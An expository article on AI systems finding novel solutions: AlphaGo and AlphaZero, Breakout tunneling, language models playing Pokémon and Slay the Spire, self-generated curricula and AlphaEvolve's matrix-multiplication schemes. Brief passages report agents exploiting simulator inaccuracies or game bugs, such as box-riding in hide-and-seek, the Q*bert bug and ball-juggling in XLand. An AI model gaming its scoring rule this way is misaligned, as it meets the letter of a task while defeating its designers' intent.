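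AlphaGo learned partly from human games, so Fan Hui is only partly right to credit move 37 to a program that learned the game for itself, free of human tradition. The policy network, trained on those games, steered the search away from the move, but the search found it because its evaluations differed from human habit. Google DeepMind quotes Lee Sedol as saying that he had considered AlphaGo merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw the move and concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." AlphaGo also meets Lehman and colleagues' definition of creativity.

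### AlphaZero's chess

AlphaZero learned without any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules and a network with random settings. A single network produces both the move probabilities **p** and the estimated result *v*. After each game of self-play, training reduces this quantity:

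*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**<sup>T</sup> log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is small when *v* is close to the actual result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. The second is small when the network's probabilities match **π**, the share of visits the search gave each move. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large.

In the two-move example, the network gave the odd move a probability of 5%, but the search gave it 69% of the visits. Training would raise that probability towards 69%, so the next search would reach the move much sooner. In this way, a move that took a long search to find can become part of the network's ordinary play, and later searches can build on it.

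In its first chess tests, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, with one minute per move. The later journal paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reported a stronger test of 1,000 games, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also clearly beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so nobody could give them exactly equal computing power. But AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

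Much of AlphaZero's chess resembled human chess, although it had never seen a human game. During training it rediscovered the 12 most common human openings and played each of them frequently. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's internal activity.

AlphaZero's style still differed from that of earlier programs. In several games against Stockfish, it gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later. Conventional programs added up points for features such as material and king safety, using weights that people had helped to set. AlphaZero's evaluation depended more on the particular position. AlphaZero also tended to advance the pawns at the edges of the board, according to an analysis of its games cited in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

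The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. The training method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy could not play Go.

### What human players learned

Professional Go players soon began to study with such programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human moves rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became more closely associated with good play. Because a program judged the moves, a player who merely copied similar programs would also score better. The study therefore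 shows that play came closer to the programs' choices, but it is weaker evidence that players understood why the moves were good.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested understanding more directly in chess. They looked for ideas inside AlphaZero that human games lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The search for ideas had four stages:

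1. Find positions in AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program, one stronger than the other, disagree about the best move.
2. Compare the network's internal activity along the line of play that the search prefers with its activity along worse lines. A candidate concept is a vector **v** with few non-zero entries for which **v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ at every step, where **z**⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and **z**⁻ the activity on a worse one. (The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something.)
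3. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and keep the concept only if this helps with new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Keep concepts that the patterns in AlphaZero's games describe better than the patterns in human games do. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Each grandmaster tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

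| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Grandmasters know how to provoke a weakness, but combining this with a long-term queen sacrifice was new.

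A grandmaster did not seem to learn another concept, which favours space and active pieces over material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues suggest that human players give more priority to king safety.

The study had only four participants, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this mix of gains and losses imply one of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero. A more serious problem is that no grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions for comparison, although the test of the software student in stage 3 included such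 a comparison. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers also raise.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores points for each brick removed. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2015 that their agent, which received only the screen image and the score, had learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball went through it and bounced between the ceiling and the top of the wall, removing many bricks without touching the paddle. Many human players know the trick too, so the surprise was more that the agent learned it than that it worked. Tunneling was also a fair way to score, unlike the bug that another program later exploited in the Atari game Q*bert.

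The agent had learned this by estimating the future reward of each action. *Graying the black box* (2016) reports that these estimates rose as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel, and peaked when the ball could get through. The rising estimates explain why the agent dug even though the largest reward came later. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) instead highlighted the parts of the screen that most affected an agent's output. Once the tunnel's location began to affect the output strongly, it continued to do so until the tunnel was finished.

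Later experiments cast doubt on whether this is planning. *ToyBox* (2018), which introduced an adjustable version of Breakout, gave trained agents boards where only one brick blocked a nearly finished tunnel. An agent that understood tunnels should aim for that brick wherever it is, but these agents hit the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), researchers moved an existing tunnel sideways, and the highlighted area did not move with it. Neither study tested DeepMind's original 2015 agent, so they do not settle what it had learned. They do show that an agent can dig tunnels on the normal board out of habit, in which case the tunnel is a valid solution that works only under the normal game's conditions.

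### General-purpose models in commercial games

The Atari agent and AlphaZero needed long training on each game, but a general-purpose language model can start playing without it. The model receives a screenshot or a description of the game and chooses an action, drawing on what it learned from text and other tasks. How much help it gets depends on the harness around it. Recent tests mostly measure whether the model can finish or win a game, rather than whether it finds strategies that are new to experts.

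Pokémon became the best-known test after David Hershey of Anthropic started a public stream of the company's model, Claude, playing it in February 2025. Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence* explains that the game tests whether a model can keep pursuing a goal, because players have to build a team and find their way through mazes over many hours. Claude Opus 4.5 once circled a gym for four days because it did not realise that it had to cut down a tree, according to HK01's *小孩輕鬆通關AI竟卡關Pokémon四天？*. GPT and Gemini models had finished a first-generation Pokémon game by then, but with tools that developers had built for them. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the game, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

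Outside help can contribute a lot to a program's success in a game. Jev, a program that only picks from a list of choices and is not a language model, finished Pokémon Red in under a week, according to its developer. Downing (2026) explains in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev when it got stuck.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls and about 24 hours. The game stayed paused while the model worked out its next inputs, so the run tested planning and spatial reasoning but not reaction speed. The harness supplied the player's position as well as screenshots. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who set up the run, does not consider it a benchmark.

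Slay the Spire, a card game with a large random element, provides better evidence because researchers can count wins over many runs. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports tests for Epoch AI, a research group. Within about six months, the best models went from barely beating the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at that setting but only 17% at the hardest. The best model at the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

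The original game is nearly ten years old, so the models may have learned about it from the many online guides and discussions. To check this, the researchers also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top humans. That setting is easier than the original's, so win rates in the two games are not comparable, but knowledge of the original cannot explain all of the models' success.

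The harness matters here too. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes a separate project in which an agent won three of ten games at the sequel's lowest difficulty. With a stored library of tactical rules, it won six of ten. Ten games per version are too few to rule out luck, but it makes sense that stored rules would help in a game with hundreds of decisions.

Practice does not always help these models the way it helped AlphaZero. Epoch AI also tests them on Earthborne Rangers, a commercial board game in which one session takes an experienced player two to four hours. In early experiments, the models' scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play and well below an expert's. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored higher on average than the median human and have occasionally matched top players.

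## How can problems be made harder automatically as a system improves?

AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Most tasks have no opponent, so someone has to decide how the difficulty should increase. To train a robot to cross rough ground, for example, a laboratory has to choose which ground the robot practises on first and when to move it to harder ground. Researchers call this ordering of tasks a curriculum. People can write one by hand, but several groups have built programs that create it during training and adjust it to the system's current ability.

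### Why a hard task may teach nothing

If every attempt at a task fails, they all earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning has nothing to shift the system towards.

Group relative policy optimization, a common method for training language models, makes this easy to calculate. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, give the weight of answer *i* in the update as follows, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

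*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight answers is correct, its weight is +2.65 and each wrong answer's weight is −0.38, so training makes the correct answer more likely. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero.

The system therefore learns from a group of eight attempts only if the group contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

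| Success rate *p* | Chance that a group of 8 teaches something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

At a success rate of 1%, about twelve in thirteen groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the computation spent on them is wasted. Larger groups help but use more computation, and even 64 attempts give only a 47% chance of at least one success. A model learns far more from tasks of medium difficulty for the same effort, so most automatic curricula select them. For example, in the 2026 paper *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, a model writes its own optimisation problems, attempts each one eight times, and discards those it solves every time or never.

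However, a task can have a middling success rate and still be useless. A model guessing coin tosses, for example, would be right about half the time however long it trained, and would learn nothing. A curriculum therefore also needs a way to check whether its tasks are sound.

### Opponents who improve together

Two equally strong players each win about half their games, so both are on the best row of the table. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used this in a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move objects and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. For the first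 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. The agents earned no points for touching a box or a ramp.

Their strategies developed in six stages:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. Some 75 million games later, the seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and jumped in.
4. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before they built anything.
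5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last. Seekers could ride a box because the simulator let agents push themselves along even with their feet off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The researchers count this among the small inaccuracies that their agents exploited. Riding was an effective move in the game as programmed, but an exploit if the aim was to learn skills that would work in the physical world. It still gave the hiders a new problem, and they responded sensibly.

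In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food. They used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. The researchers had hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food.

Competition alone did not produce all six stages. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and held the team sizes, boxes and starting positions constant, only two stages appeared. The skills also transferred poorly, as agents that had first played hide-and-seek did slightly better than agents trained from scratch on only three of five new tests. On the tests of handling objects, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. The researchers think this game is unlikely to produce more than six stages.

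### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

An alternative to a changing opponent is a changing environment. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A walker gained points for moving forward and lost 100 if it fell. A course counted as solved if the walker reached the end with at least 230 points. POET starts with flat ground and a walker with random settings, and then repeats these steps:

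1. Copy courses on which the resident walker scores at least 200, changing some obstacles at random.
2. Keep a new course only if the walker it inherits scores between 50 and 300 there, and give priority to courses unlike earlier ones. When there are too many courses, drop the oldest.
3. Train each walker on its own course.
4. From time to time, try every walker on the other courses, and replace a resident that a newcomer beats.

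Wang and colleagues then took three hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best scores in five runs were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers had learned to go forward and stop before the first dangerous obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

To test whether any curriculum would have produced this result, the researchers also tried a conventional one, which started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step towards the target course. Walkers trained this way often reached the easiest class of targets but not the two harder ones. POET solved no course in the hardest class when the researchers turned off the transfer of walkers between courses.

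In one case, POET improved a walker's performance on flat ground by transferring a copy to a harder course and back. The original walker had learned to shuffle along on bent legs. On the harder course, which had small stumps, the copy kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. Back on flat ground, it reached 349 points. The original reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and it still had not learned to stand after 3,000 more rounds on flat ground.

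The comparison favours POET in two ways. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and the conventional curriculum received only as much training as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to each target. POET also trained walkers on many other courses in the same run, which took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

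### The stepping-stone argument

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two of POET's creators, had long argued that aiming directly at an ambitious goal often fails. Stanley's favourite example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one they liked and looking at random variations of it. He once picked an image that resembled an alien's face, and a few rounds later its eyes had turned into the wheels of a car. Somebody trying to breed a car would have had no reason to keep the face. Stanley and Lehman call such intermediate results stepping stones. A scoring rule that measures closeness to the goal will discard any stepping stones that do not resemble it.

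The car example illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it, because Stanley chose it for its good outcome and people don't report the faces that led nowhere. Picbreeder's search was also partly directed, since a person judged every picture.

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, allowed a proper test. It is an evolutionary algorithm that ignores the goal and scores a candidate *x* by how much its behaviour differs from that of its *k* nearest neighbours, including an archive of earlier candidates:

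novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ distance(*x*, neighbour)

In their best-known experiment, a simulated robot had to navigate a maze, and its behaviour was defined as its final position. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit kept sending robots into dead ends near the exit and succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39.

A closed maze contains only so many places to end up, so a search that keeps finding new ones will reach the exit sooner or later. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off, and novelty search rarely succeeded. Baker and colleagues found something similar in their hide-and-seek experiments with a related method, which rewards agents for reaching situations they have seldom seen. The agents moved boxes often when the program counted only the boxes' positions. When it also counted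 rotation and speed, they moved the boxes much less, because they had many easier ways to produce something new. Someone had to decide in advance which differences were interesting. Baker and colleagues conclude that undirected exploration scales poorly to complex environments.

These results support the claim that ignoring the goal helps when the scoring rule is misleading and the range of possible behaviours is small, but not the broader claim that Stanley and Lehman sometimes make. POET combines the two approaches by training each walker to improve an ordinary score and using novelty only to help choose new courses.

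### Task generators for broad training

POET's courses differ only in their obstacles. DeepMind wanted an agent that could handle games it had never played, which required a much wider range of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and combines them with games and other players. A player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to stay out of an opponent's sight.

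Most random tasks are useless to a particular agent at a particular time. XLand therefore runs the agent and a player that acts at random ten times each on every proposed task, and accepts the task only if it passes three tests:

- The agent seldom gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
- The agent usually does better than the random player, so the task is not out of reach.
- The random player scores badly, so success requires some skill.

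The thresholds for "high" and "better" also evolve during training, because thresholds that help a beginner may hold back a stronger agent. Over five generations of agents, the accepted tasks shifted towards stronger opponents and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed that shift. In one comparison, agents trained without this task selection scored about 65% lower.

The final agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a human could do. This is a low bar, since a single moment of success was enough. One hand-made test shows more about how well it played. The agent had to keep a ball from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. A fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the ball, scoring while it was briefly in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for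 the rest of the game. Further training replaced something close to an exploit with a valid solution under the same scoring rule.

A successor, the Adaptive Agent, had to discover the rules as it played. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a version of XLand with more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks, in which two objects might vanish or turn into a third when they touch. The agent got several tries at each task and could remember the earlier ones. DeepMind compared random task selection with two automatic curricula. One compared the agent's results with those of a player that did nothing, and discarded tasks from which the agent seemed to have little to learn. The other kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible. Both clearly beat random selection, and the archive worked best, especially when the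 agent had many tries.

On 30 hand-made tasks, the agent improved from one try to the next about as quickly as human players did. The humans complained of a lagging display, so their absolute scores are harder to compare. But the agent failed one human-solvable task that required using an object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, and a curriculum can only select from the tasks its generator produces.

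### Language models that set themselves problems

A language model can write problems as well as solve them, so researchers don't need to build a special world. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model does both jobs with short computer programs. It writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model must then work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python supplies the answer, so the model doesn't need to know it when setting the problem.

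If the model solves a problem in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the problem-setter's reward is 1 − *s*, or zero when *s* is 0 or 1. This tends to favour hard problems, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts at a problem whose true success rate is *p*, the expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is highest when *p* is about 26%.

Training only on these programming problems raised the average mathematics benchmark score of a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from 23.9% to 39.1%. Overall gains were larger for larger models: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Results also depended on the starting model. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-written problems. The "zero" in the name refers only to practice problems,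 as all these models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code.

R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, doesn't use Python. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. If a fraction *q* of the answers match it, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|*q* − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

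After three rounds, the average mathematics score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 49.2 to 54.7. When the researchers instead trained a Solver on questions from an untrained Challenger, the score rose to 51.9. So about half the gain came from simply practising on self-made questions, and the rest from matching the questions to the Solver's ability. The second and third rounds together added only 1.3 points.

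AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trains on problems it generates itself in order to prove a particular theorem. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If a theorem is so hard that all its attempts fail, AlphaProof has nothing to learn from. It therefore generates a huge number of variants of the theorem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on those it can prove until it can prove the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after days of computation. With the variants as stepping stones, AlphaProof can work towards a fixed goal, which POET cannot do.

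Researchers have since extended self-made curricula to tasks that need outside information. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine. As the model improves, the problem-setter receives less reward for simple questions, so it starts writing ones that require several linked searches.

### Where self-made curricula stall

The most obvious danger is that the official answer may be wrong. Suppose R-Zero's Solver answers a question correctly three times out of ten and makes the same mistake five times. The mistake becomes the official answer, the Challenger earns the maximum reward because agreement is exactly 50%, and training then makes the mistake more common. Huang and colleagues point out that their filter removes questions with very little agreement, which are often badly worded. But it also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, whose official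 answers are most likely to be right. Checking answers with Python or Lean avoids this problem, but only for tasks that a computer can check.

Problems a system writes for itself can also become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which questions look different but require the same reasoning, such as one equation retold with trains and then with water tanks. With measures against this, its questions got harder over five rounds: the first-round Solver correctly answered 55% of the questions from the first round but only 41% of those from the fifth. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the loss of diversity begins early in training, around when the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity miss it. It proposes that this happens because nothing checks a question in ordinary language the way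 the rules of a game check a move.

The solver's answers can also lose variety. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a run in which the solver began to give nearly the same answer every time. It then solved each problem either always or never, so it could learn nothing from a group of attempts at the same problem. The self-made problems added almost nothing to its final performance. A different training algorithm kept its answers varied.

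Several remedies bring in material from outside the loop. The method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the problem-setter a few human-written examples and mixes human-written problems of medium difficulty into the training. SPICE, which *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) discusses, bases its questions on passages from a large collection of documents. Both methods increase variety by relying more on human data.

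No comparable remedy exists yet for tasks without checkable answers, such as interpreting a poem. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that the problem-setter cannot measure a success rate for these tasks, so the ones it sets may swing between trivial and far too hard. The problem-setter also tends to choose tidy, familiar tasks over rare and demanding ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor.

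## How do searches guided by language models find new algorithms?

Most of the systems in the previous section learned by changing a model's parameters. A language model can also search for a solution without changing its parameters, by rewriting programs that a computer then runs and scores. This is the evolutionary algorithm from the walking-robot example, except that a language model proposes the changes instead of a random number generator. The best-known such system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

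### The AlphaEvolve loop

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring rule that returns one or more numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
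3. Ask a language model for an improvement. It usually answers with passages of the old code and new code to replace them.
4. Apply the change, run the new program and score it.
5. Store the program with its scores, and return to step 1.

The faster model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, generates most of the ideas, and the stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, occasionally generates better ones. The database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, an approach borrowed from MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the six-legged robot's library of gaits. The user can also arrange the tests from easiest to hardest, so that weak programs fail early and use little computing time.

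AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (2023), used the same basic idea on a smaller scale.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| **What it changes** | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| **Time to score a program** | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips |
| **Attempts needed** | Millions | Thousands |
| **Language models** | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Better results from stronger ones |

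FunSearch found new methods for packing items into bins. It also found larger cap sets than were previously known, but did not determine how large they can get. Cap sets are sets of points with no three in a line. Chen and Jiang (2026) therefore overstate the result in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* when they credit FunSearch with solving the cap set problem.

The drop from millions of attempts to thousands is the most striking difference in the table. Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve contribute to its performance by removing them one at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small model, left out the background information, or let only one function change. Results also got worse without the evolutionary part, when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier attempts. Each result is an average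 of only three runs.

### Why search for programs instead of objects?

Mathematicians often want an object, such as a network or an arrangement of spheres, rather than a program. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to explain the advantage of searching for programs. The task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. An ordinary search would add or remove one line at a time. There are 1,225 possible lines and therefore about 10<sup>369</sup> possible networks, and many of these are messy arrangements that no single change can improve.

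The best network is highly symmetrical, so a short program can describe it. Many irregular networks probably have no short description, so a search through short programs will tend to skip them. Several programs can also produce the same network, which gives the search more than one way to find it.

But a call to a language model costs much more than adding a line to a network, so an ordinary search can test far more candidates for the same money. AlphaEvolve's search mode addresses this by evolving programs that are themselves search methods. Each program receives the best object found so far and has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve it. Its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to the model can then lead to millions of quick trials. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to do well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do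 better later. The final object may come from a chain of these programs, so the process can be hard to interpret even when the object is simple.

In generalizer mode, a program must instead construct a good object for any size *n*, and is scored on its results across many sizes. This is harder, but a successful program contains a general rule that a mathematician can study. Georgiev and colleagues found that such programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve was given earlier solutions only for small *n*.

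### Multiplying four-by-four matrices

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of two 4 by 4 matrices takes four multiplications, so the schoolbook method needs 16 × 4 = 64. For 2 by 2 matrices it needs eight, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, give his seven products:

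- *p*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>11</sub>(*b*<sub>12</sub> − *b*<sub>22</sub>)
- *p*<sub>2</sub> = (*a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>)*b*<sub>22</sub>
- *p*<sub>3</sub> = (*a*<sub>21</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>)*b*<sub>11</sub>
- *p*<sub>4</sub> = (*a*<sub>12</sub> − *a*<sub>22</sub>)(*b*<sub>21</sub> + *b*<sub>22</sub>)
- *p*<sub>5</sub> = (*a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>)(*b*<sub>11</sub> + *b*<sub>22</sub>)
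- *p*<sub>6</sub> = *a*<sub>22</sub>(*b*<sub>21</sub> − *b*<sub>11</sub>)
- *p*<sub>7</sub> = (*a*<sub>21</sub> − *a*<sub>11</sub>)(*b*<sub>11</sub> + *b*<sub>12</sub>)

Additions and subtractions then produce the four entries of the answer. For example, *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> gives the top right entry, *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>12</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub>, because the *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub> terms cancel.

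These formulas never swap the order of an *a* and a *b*, so they still work if the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again to compute each block product, multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

The same nesting makes a small saving grow. A scheme that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with *r* multiplications can handle *n* by *n* matrices with

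*r*<sup>log₄ *n*</sup> = *n*<sup>log₄ *r*</sup>

multiplications when *n* is a power of 4. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the nesting has five levels, and 49⁵ is about 282 million. With 48 multiplications at each level instead, the total would be 48⁵, or about 255 million.

Some older schemes use fewer than 49 multiplications but cannot be nested, usually because they assume that *xy* = *yx*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices.

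In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications that can be nested but works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Unwanted terms are easier to cancel in this arithmetic because any term that appears twice vanishes. AlphaTensor, a modified AlphaZero, treated the problem as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products the answer needs. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce the grid to zeros in as few moves as possible.

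AlphaEvolve instead modified the search program. It started from a standard program that guesses a scheme with a given number of multiplications, then adjusts the scheme's coefficients to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve ran each new version on several matrix sizes from many random starting points, and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them. A program could therefore improve its score by becoming more reliable, even before it broke a record. Thompson's first scoring rule for his tone circuit had failed because it gave no credit for partial progress.

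Fifteen successive changes produced the improved search program. Among other things, it added random noise that faded during the run, overwrote some coefficients at random, and gradually pulled the rest towards whole and half numbers. Rounding the coefficients then gave an exact scheme, which a computer can check by multiplying out all the terms.

The evolved programs improved the records for 14 matrix sizes. For 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, they found a scheme with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues present this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. But Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had already announced a similar result with complex numbers in a November 2024 journal article.

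| Scheme for 4 by 4 matrices | Multiplications | Kind of arithmetic | Exponent log₄ *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | Any | 3 |
| Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | Any | 2.807 |
| AlphaTensor's | 47 | Modulo 2 only | 2.777 |
| AlphaEvolve's | 48 | Complex numbers | 2.792 |
| Dumas and colleagues' | 48 | Any in which division by 2 is possible | 2.792 |

### What is one multiplication worth?

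The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that the 48-multiplication scheme had much practical or theoretical value. Davis (2025) points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. For matrices of ordinary numbers, the scheme would therefore need between 50 and 144 multiplications, which is more than Strassen's 49. Mathematicians also already knew a method with a much lower exponent, about 2.37, although it is far too cumbersome to use.

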